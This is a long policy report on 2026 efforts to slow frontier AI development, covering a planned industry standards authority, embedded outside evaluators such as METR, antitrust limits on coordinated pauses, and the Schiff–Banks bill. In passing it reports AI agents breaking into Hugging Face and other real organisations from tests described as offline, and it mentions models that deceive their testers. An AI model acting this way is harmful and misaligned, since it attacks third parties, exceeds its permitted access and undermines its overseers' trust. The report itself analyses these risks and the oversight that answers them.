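A regulator could warn developers almost as quickly without exposing anyone's secrets. After receiving a report like Anthropic's, it could send every developer a short notice saying that some tests described as offline have internet access, that models have attacked real organisations from them, and that developers should check their records. The notice would not name any company or contractor, or reveal more about a model's abilities than rivals already assume. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services pass reports to other parts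 of government, but none of the three rules requires such a notice.

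## The calls to slow down and the planned industry standards authority

In July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which gathered 1,171 signatures. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They wrote that society might need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development.

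Signing didn't commit anyone to use those tools, and a signatory could want the ability to slow down without planning to use it. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, so influential people at four rival developers supported having that ability. But they were making a request to a government, and they didn't promise each other anything.

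Seventy-six signatories added personal comments, and their views differed widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote only of a "possible need" for coordination, though he wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Meta AI's Shengjia Zhao called for responsibility and thoughtfulness and didn't mention slowing down. Only about one in fifteen signatories left a comment, so nobody can tell from the comments how many wanted an immediate slowdown.

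Schulman also hoped the statement would create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. This could help in a Stag Hunt, because a company that sees senior people at a rival sign the same statement might be slightly more confident that the rival would hold back. However, most of the signatories don't decide when their company releases a model.

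OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was similarly tentative that month. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him telling a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

### What Amodei proposed

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown and gave two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. He thought this had sharply accelerated progress since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was forecasting what agents could do, so his forecast could still be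 right if no such attack happens in 2027.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
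3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei had called for a slowdown, but he hadn't promised one.

The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* describes how Amodei divided the third step into levels of difficulty. The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, followed by a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The hardest would be a substantial limit on the overall pace of development. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with enough to deter the other.

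Amodei says that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks the usual objection to a slowdown, that developers wouldn't know what to do with the extra time, was a good one in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers could learn little from them about those dangers. The six-week minimum for Anthropic's November hold is about a ninth of the shorter period he mentions, one year, and the hold delayed one stage of training at one company.

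### Three versions of a slowdown

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all supported Amodei's call within days, but they didn't all mean the same thing. Amodei wanted companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Altman wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs. On that view, a company slows down as a side effect of being careful, without anyone setting a limit.

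Musk's version was weaker still. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. His first response had been only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman had fully endorsed the plan.

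A company could finish a model in January and keep it from customers until April, while its own researchers use it to build the next one. That delay would satisfy Musk but do little about Amodei's first concern, because recursive self-improvement happens inside the company.

| Text or statement | What it asks for | What its backers promised to do themselves |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Government help to develop tools for pacing | Nothing |
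| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Slower progress, evaluators, common limits and international agreements | Anthropic would admit evaluators |
| Altman's statements, September | Pacing and a federal safety framework | OpenAI would admit evaluators and slow down, by an unspecified amount |
| Musk's replies, September | Possibly withholding new capabilities | Nothing |
| Amodei's second essay, 30 November | A law covering evaluators, speed limits and more | Anthropic would delay one training run by at least six weeks |

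*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman, speaking to the UN Security Council on 23 September, promised to slow down. It is hard to hold him to that promise because only OpenAI knows how fast it would otherwise have gone.

In his second essay, Amodei moved from voluntary steps towards legislation. He wants a law to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. He also wants it to control the pace of frontier development as a whole and set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement. Unlike a voluntary agreement, a law could bind companies that don't want to cooperate.

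### From private talks to a planned authority

In July, Hassabis proposed that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that grew out of his proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

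The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had been discussing a standards body before Amodei published his September essay. Their leaders' endorsements of a slower pace on 12 September were therefore somewhat less spontaneous than they looked. But the reported talks about common testing standards are weak evidence that the companies had also agreed to slow down.

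On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to set up the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to Stan, its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The companies had first wanted federal oversight. According to Li's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, the White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public-private regulator. The order stalled after Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further.

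According to Li, the Authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments
- certify independent auditors.

The second and third of these would address weaknesses in the existing arrangements. Developers reported the summer's incidents on very different timetables, and companies could choose how to keep most of their earlier pledges. If the Authority had existed and required members to warn one another of an incident within, say, three days, Google would have had to tell its rivals about its break-ins soon after they happened. It isn't known whether the reports would go to other developers, the public or only the Authority.

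The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISI, the US government's testing office, already does some of this work, but some members doubted it had the resources to keep up. Others might reasonably ask why the industry should pay for a second testing body instead of a bigger CAISI. Hassabis expected his version to need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract good engineers and pay for computing power. The three companies haven't published a budget or said how they would divide the cost.

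Membership was also undecided. The group expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of evaluations, though a developer could be added later if one of its models crossed a capability threshold. The Authority would set that threshold, which would need to be low enough to cover dangerous models but high enough that small companies wouldn't have to pay for tests designed around the biggest developers' products.

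Li names several people the group had discussed for senior posts, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The group had not yet approached some of its candidates. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, was a possible scientific adviser. If she took the job while METR was evaluating Anthropic, she would be advising a body that certifies organisations like her own.

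OpenAI has confirmed the talks, but nearly everything else known about the plan comes from The Information's unnamed sources. As of early December 2026, none of the three companies appears to have announced a launch. On 30 November, Amodei reviewed progress on his three steps and mentioned evaluators, the White House Accord and an incident hotline with China, but not the Authority. The Authority is best treated as a plan whose target date hasn't yet passed.

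### What FINRA has that the Authority would lack

FINRA is a private organisation, but its power comes from the Securities Exchange Act, which requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA, approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

| | FINRA | The planned Authority |
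|---|---|---|
| Legal backing | Federal law, with supervision by the SEC | None reported |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerage firms | Undecided, and voluntary without a new law |
| Rules | The SEC must approve most of them | The Authority would write its own |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspensions, expulsion, and bans on individuals | Not set out |
| Funding | Mainly fees from the firms it regulates | Probably industry |

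The Authority would rely on the industry's money, as FINRA does, but the main difference is what happens to an expelled member. A brokerage that FINRA expels generally loses the right to do business with the public. If the Authority told a developer to hold a model for two months because it failed a test, and the developer refused, the Authority could expel the developer and publish the reason, but the developer could still sell the model.

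Expulsion might still hurt a company if large customers, insurers or government buyers insisted on certified models. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma, it would deter the company only if the lost sales outweighed what it gained by releasing alone. Members could also agree by contract to pay a penalty for breaking the rules, but a developer that expected to break them could avoid the penalty by not joining.

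In a Stag Hunt, the Authority could be useful even without strong sanctions if its auditors could credibly report that a company's rivals were holding back. Much would then depend on the quality of the audits. Askell and colleagues' comparison of the nuclear and chemical industries suggests that a government regulator in the background would help.

The planners have little reason to claim that the Authority would be enough by itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was more sceptical and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new organisation.

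### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has gone furthest in carrying out Amodei's first step. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

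The negotiations had been difficult. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. METR publicly asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or access limits. Anthropic became more flexible, according to a person familiar with the talks, and is now developing three levels of access.

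| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second level | METR |

At the second and third levels, Anthropic can't veto a finding about risk. Evaluators can publicly challenge a redaction as long as they don't reveal what Anthropic removed.

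METR published two assessments on 5 November. One of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but said those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is good evidence that METR could publish an unwelcome opinion, at least when it accepted the company's main conclusion.

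The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of the arrangement. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, since knowledge of a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous, but a company protecting a commercial lead would give the same reason. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

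Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk about verifying or auditing safety claims, because companies don't yet make standardised claims that anyone could check and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant can audit a company's books in private because accounting rules already exist. Researchers are still working out the equivalent rules for AI, and they can't easily do so if most of the evidence is secret. A second evaluator with the same access could at least check METR's reading of the evidence, but METR is the only evaluator Anthropic has placed at the third level.

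The evaluators' independence is a separate problem. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, but Anthropic chooses its own evaluators. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that such audits remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies publish firm commitments.

*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, alleges that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and both claims could be true. The article also says that Anthropic is paying Accenture, another of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. Accenture is too large for $200 million a year to make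 the whole firm dependent on Anthropic, but a team whose main client was Anthropic might hesitate to publish a damaging report.

OpenAI's matching promise is harder to assess because the company doesn't appear to have published terms as detailed as Anthropic's. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too. In December, Mowshowitz credited the labs with letting evaluators in, but concluded that the labs weren't giving them the full employee-like access they had promised, largely to protect their intellectual property. The White House Accord's 31 December deadline for hiring an external auditor applies to both companies, as Reuters reported, but an external auditor need not have a desk, a badge or the right to publish.

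The details at OpenAI matter because an evaluator needs access to both companies to assure each that the other is keeping a promise to hold back. With access only to Anthropic, METR could only assure OpenAI that Anthropic was keeping its promise.

### Objections from rivals and the White House

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, and Cohere signed the Paris Call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic in November. But he objects to a few companies from one country writing rules for everybody else, and particularly to Amodei's idea of a government waiver from antitrust law. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver or new legislation before it acted on safety. Amodei's later proposals for a law better address Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules, since elected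 legislators would write them. The planned Authority does much less to address it, as three of Cohere's largest competitors are designing it without government oversight.

Zuckerberg reportedly objected to the draft order for a public and private regulator, and he had questioned the need for new AI rules more generally. Some of his senior staff disagreed, at least partly. Meta's vice-president for AI research and its director of alignment and risk signed the July statement, as did Zhao. In September, Amodei argued, without naming Zuckerberg, that regulating all US frontier developers would be the most effective way to slow down because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate.

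Huang called the industry's warnings "irresponsible" and said that predictions that AI would destroy humanity were "not grounded on science". At a meeting with King Charles in September, he argued that each company was responsible for releasing its own models safely and that a coordinated pause wasn't the answer, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). The signatories of the July statement had already given the standard reply, that a company under competitive pressure may not slow down even when it should. Amodei's essay also gives some evidence against leaving safety decisions to individual companies, since he points out that several developers had had similar incidents. Huang is less opposed to stopping than he sounds, since he said days after the meeting that labs unable to make their models safe should shut down.

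The Trump administration's objection was mainly about China. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump also dismissed warnings about AI's dangers as hoaxes. The Los Angeles Times quotes posts about pacing in which Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", though he wasn't answering Trump directly. Amodei accepted that losing to an authoritarian state would be a disaster, but argued that slowing self-improvement from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage. He also wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while negotiating with it. Beijing may be reluctant to accept that combination, given that the state-run Global Times described his proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

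## What antitrust law lets competitors agree

Aidan Gomez accused the leading American labs of forming a cartel, which is a group of competitors that agree not to compete in some respect. The Sherman Act has banned cartels in the United States since 1890. Section 1 of the Act outlaws every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Read literally, that would cover almost any business deal, since a company that promises a machine to one customer can't sell it to another. Courts therefore apply the section only to agreements that restrain competition unreasonably.

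Many parties can bring antitrust cases, as Felstead explains in his 2025 paper. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases, and the department can also bring criminal ones. State attorneys general, customers and rivals can sue too, and a private plaintiff who wins normally collects three times its losses. Companies could therefore still be sued over a joint safety project that the federal government has approved.

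### How courts judge an agreement

Courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, which means they don't ask whether a particular agreement did any good. These are mainly agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Felstead gives examples that AI developers might agree to without realising they are illegal, and good intentions wouldn't be a defence. Two companies could set a minimum price for their safest models so that both can afford safety research, or one could take business customers and the other consumers to avoid duplicating work.

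Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing benefits to competition against harms. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have got the same benefit with a milder restriction.

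Suppose two developers agree to test each other's models for 30 days before every release. A customer sues because the agreement delays new models. The developers reply that tested models are more reliable and so compete better. The customer could answer that ten days would have been enough, or that the developers could have tested the models without promising to wait for the results.

Safety is hard to argue under this rule. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) doubts that courts would be much more receptive to AI companies, though he thinks they might make some allowance for catastrophic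 risks that fall mostly on third parties. A developer can still argue that testing improves its product. But the case for a coordinated pause rests on the claim that competition itself makes AI more dangerous, which is very close to the engineers' argument.

### Telling agreement from parallel conduct

A company can watch and copy its rivals without breaking Section 1. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because it showed only that the companies had behaved alike, and each might have had its own reasons for not entering the others' territories.

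Plaintiffs therefore need further evidence, such as messages between the companies or a decision that made business sense for each company only if the others did the same. OpenAI's training pause in the summer of 2026 would be weak evidence of an agreement, because its agents had just broken into Hugging Face and it had reason to pause regardless of what its rivals did. A court would be much more suspicious if four companies delayed finished models in the same week, with no accident or test result to explain the delays.

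Plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow down. They can point out that the labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, and that three of them had earlier talked privately about a standards body. The talks show that those three had an opportunity to agree, but the plaintiffs would still need evidence of an agreement to hold something back.

Competitors can also reach an agreement without speaking. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each distributor took part knowing that the chain had invited the others. In June 2026, Anthropic said publicly that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably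 did the same. If its rivals had paused within days, a plaintiff might have argued that the statement was an invitation and that they had accepted it by pausing.

Lobbying is much safer under antitrust law, because since the 1960s the Supreme Court has generally let competitors ask the government together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government for help, and this protection covers much of that request.

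### Four acts in order of risk

The table ranks four kinds of cooperation, mostly following Felstead's analysis.

| Act | Likely treatment | What would add risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a vulnerability | Rule of reason; low risk | Including launch dates, prices or customer data |
| Testing each other's models | Rule of reason; fairly low risk | Using unreleased models, or promising to wait for the results |
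| Adopting a common safety standard | Rule of reason; moderate risk | Shutting out rivals, or capping safety as well as setting a minimum |
| Jointly delaying a release | Possibly illegal per se | Making the delay binding |

A warning about a jailbreak helps the recipient fix its product and needn't affect when anyone sells a model or at what price. Even so, lawyers have made companies cautious. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, as saying that antitrust law had made members take a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they hadn't discussed how to counter it. This fits OpenAI's confirmation that it shares evidence of distillation through the Forum. A joint response is riskier than a joint investigation because an agreement among three companies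 to refuse service to the same customer may look like a boycott.

The article calls antitrust fears a central reason that companies don't work together more, and reports that employees say the same in private. But companies may find it convenient to blame the law. Commercial rivalry also discourages some warnings, and changing antitrust law wouldn't change that.

Felstead thinks that testing a rival's models is also unlikely to cause serious legal trouble. The 2025 pilot between OpenAI and Anthropic carried especially little legal risk because both companies tested models that were already on sale. Testing before release would be more useful for safety, but it is riskier under antitrust law because access to an unreleased model would let a tester infer commercially sensitive facts about its rival's plans.

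A common standard can help customers compare products, but the companies that write it can use it against competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, packed a standards meeting with recruits to vote down a plastic alternative. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as lobbying exempt from antitrust law, even though many governments routinely adopted the code as law. A planned body like the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be easier to defend if smaller developers had a real say in its rules, and harder to defend if the rules mainly disqualified models that the founders didn't sell.

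### A pause by one company and a pause by contract

Felstead's 2025 paper applies the law to the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. If a developer pauses alone under public pressure, it has made no agreement that Section 1 could forbid. If it signs a contract with its rivals to pause whenever one of their models fails a test, it has agreed to limit output, and a court might condemn the contract per se. The public might notice no difference, since either pause could keep the same two models off the market for the same two months.

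A shared auditor would make an agreement somewhat easier to defend. Each company would sign a separate contract with the auditor, which would apply objective tests and leave the companies no choice about when to pause. Felstead thinks this could support an argument for judging the agreement under the rule of reason. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, so the arrangement might be a joint limit on output. A pause required by law would create no antitrust problem.

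Courts have sometimes declined to apply the per se rule to output limits. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court recognised that sports teams have to agree on some restrictions, such as the number of players, or there would be no games to sell. AI developers would struggle to use that argument, since they already sell models without agreeing on restrictions. They might do better arguing that courts have little experience with the arrangement, which is another ground for an exception.

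OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival shows how small the difference can be between pausing alone and pausing by agreement. If OpenAI simply stopped competing, Felstead argues, it would be acting alone. But it also promised to "start assisting" the other project, and the other company would presumably have to accept that help. The two would then have an agreement that included OpenAI no longer making a competing product.

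The features that would make a pause trustworthy also carry the greatest antitrust risk. In his 2026 article, Felstead points out that commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defection also prove that an agreement exists. In a Stag Hunt, an auditor's report that both companies had stopped training could give each the assurance it needs to hold back, but a plaintiff could use the same report in court as evidence of an agreement.

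### Existing routes to certainty

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, recommends this business review procedure for AI security coalitions, partly so that a defensive coalition doesn't become a front for a cartel. A review often takes months, which might suit a long-term testing programme, but a company that discovers a new jailbreak can't wait that long to warn others. Even if the department says it wouldn't challenge the plan, a customer or a state can still sue.

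The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives qualifying joint research and testing more protection. It guarantees that courts will judge this work by the rule of reason, and lets companies that notify the government limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses, instead of three times that amount. Felstead expects the Act to cover much joint work on safety tests. However, its main protection applies to people "making or performing a contract", so two engineers who compare notes by phone might not qualify. The Act also excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products, so it probably doesn't protect an agreement to delay releases.

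The Act also protects standards organisations, but only if their procedures provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. Three companies writing rules for an industry without their competitors might not meet those conditions. Even if their organisation qualified, this part of the Act wouldn't automatically protect the companies themselves.

A third law covers ordinary cyber threats. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust shouldn't prevent legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Companies remained nervous, and 20 months later Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which explicitly said that such sharing doesn't violate antitrust law. The Act was due to expire in 2025, so its protection depends on renewals. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Sen. Schiff's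 office, still treated the protection as current law in July, but said that nothing equivalent existed for AI threats. The Act fits a warning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a company's servers fairly well, but it probably wouldn't cover a warning that a model deceives its testers.

Until the last weeks of the Biden administration, companies could also consult general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the two agencies had published in 2000. The agencies then withdrew them, and CEI, a think tank that favours free markets, complained that the agencies offered no replacement. In 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance, and several groups asked them to address AI safety. According to Just Security, the agencies had issued nothing on the subject by 4 August.

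### The Schiff–Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would create an antitrust exemption specifically for AI security. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran stealing, distilling or weaponising AI in a way that seriously threatens national security
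- AI that substantially helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, nuclear, radiological or offensive cyber weapon
- serious disruption to critical infrastructure
- AI that substantially weakens people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down
- AI that improves itself, or greatly helps AI to improve, and so creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- unauthorised access to AI that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

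Companies could exchange information and assistance on these risks. The list doesn't include sycophancy, one of the main flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models. Sharing findings about it may well be lawful anyway, but the companies couldn't rely on this exemption.

The bill also covers joint delays, including limits on training and development. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI both find that their new models can plan attacks on power grids, and they agree to delay releasing them for 60 days. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction, but they could start the delay without waiting for a reply.

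If a customer sued, the two companies would have to show that they had more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce the risk. "Exclusively" means that only an insubstantial part of the action may serve another purpose. An email suggesting that they had chosen 60 days to protect sales of their existing models could defeat the defence. Even if they proved their case, the attorney general could seek an injunction by showing that the delay was likely to increase the listed risks overall, perhaps because it would let a less careful developer take the lead.

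These are serious safeguards, but the bill sets no maximum length for a delay and doesn't require anyone independent to confirm the danger. The notice would also stay secret, and the Justice Department could use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction and then to seek it. As the bill is written, the department couldn't pass the notice to CAISI, the government office that tests models for such dangers. Outsiders might see two companies delay models at the same time without learning that they had agreed to do so.

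An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated 18 June, gave companies less certainty. It protected the exchange of information to coordinate a delay but didn't expressly protect the agreement to delay. It also let the attorney general or the FTC remove the protection by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or in an unreasonably anticompetitive way. A company's lawyers might hesitate to rely on protection that an agency could cancel on its own judgement.

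Sen. Banks's office (2026) presented the July bill mainly as a defence against China and called it a narrow safe harbour. Google endorsed the bill, according to a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases. The *Just Security* article also supports it but isn't neutral, since its authors' institute advised the sponsors and had drafted its own proposal a year earlier.

Supporters also tried to pass an exemption through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always enacts. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year. The headline's past tense suggests it may not have survived. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National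 Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Lawmakers were still negotiating in late November, and *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) describes a dispute about chip exports, not antitrust. If Congress doesn't pass the exemption before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses.

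### Who needs a waiver, and who might benefit

Amodei wants a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors can coordinate on safety. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for one before acting. They disagree less than it seems, because a company can admit outside evaluators or delay its own model without consulting anyone, but it can't so easily agree with its rivals on a limit on the pace of development. According to Just Security, OpenAI has previously suggested that antitrust concerns are a barrier to working together on security.

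The administration has been hostile to a broader request. Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that companies had asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would let them slow development together. In business, a moat is a barrier that protects a company from competitors. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes similar worries among lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies.

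Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called competition between model developers healthy, citing almost weekly releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. He was more worried about monopolies in chips, energy and construction. That gives him a reason to be wary of a waiver, because joint delays would make those releases less frequent.

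Whether an exemption would entrench the leaders depends on what they agree to do. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google pause for three months while Cohere and Meta keep working, their lead shrinks. If the three instead write a standard that requires $20 million of testing per model, and large customers insist on it, a start-up may have to give up, while the three can easily afford the testing. Entrenchment is therefore a stronger objection to common standards than to voluntary pauses, although courts treat pauses more severely. The Schiff–Banks bill doesn't require companies to let smaller competitors help write a standard.

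### The European Union

The EU also bans agreements that restrict competition, under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The article covers "concerted practices" as well, meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement, so two developers could break EU law by telling each other their launch dates, even if neither promised anything.

EU law is more favorable to joint research. Felstead quotes a 2023 regulation which says that cooperation is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. But competitors qualify for automatic protection only if their combined market share is 25% or less, and the biggest AI developers might exceed that limit. Partners above it can still try to justify a project on its merits.

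Technical cooperation between competitors can break antitrust law. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The carmakers were allowed to work together on the technology, but not to agree to do no better than the legal minimum. AI developers that adopt a common safety standard would be wise to state that any of them may exceed it.

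An American exemption wouldn't apply in Europe. If OpenAI and Anthropic used the Schiff–Banks bill to delay two models worldwide, European customers would have to wait too, and the companies would need a separate justification under EU law.

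## Measuring whether information sharing works

Companies that want an antitrust exemption for sharing safety information would have a better case if they could show that sharing makes their models safer. The Frontier Model Forum has claimed "concrete" improvements but hasn't published any numbers. Besides the number of warnings shared, an evaluator would need to know what the companies found but didn't share, how long the warnings took to arrive, and whether attacks became harder afterwards.

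### Five indicators

Evaluators first need to decide what members ought to share. In this section, a qualifying item is a finding that belongs to one of the three categories in the Forum's agreement (vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern) and meets an agreed minimum severity. Members could use the Forum's jailbreak ratings to set that minimum for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, but they would have to agree on one for everything else.

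| Indicator | Data source | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of qualifying items that a company sends | An auditor's sample of the company's internal findings | Rate findings just below the minimum, or stop writing them down |
| Spread of contributions across members | The channel's records | Split one finding into ten, or send trivial ones |
| Delay from discovery to receipt | The sender's records and the recipient's acknowledgement | Record the discovery late |
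| Delay from receipt to fix | The recipient's repair records and an outside retest | Block the exact prompt but not slight variations on it |
| Reduction in risk | Repeated attacks by outside testers | Share the flaws that are easiest to fix, or train the model on the test |

An auditor can catch some missing findings by looking at what the company did. If it changed a filter in March to block a new kind of prompt, somebody there must have found the prompt. Payments to outside researchers who report flaws are also evidence of findings.

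The simplest measures of how evenly members contribute are the largest contributor's share of the total and the number of members that sent nothing. A company that tests more will find more, so the shares needn't be equal. If one company finds 100 flaws and sends 20, while another finds ten and sends all ten, the first contributes twice as much but withholds 80. Recipients could also mark each item as useful, duplicate or unusable, so that trivial ones don't count.

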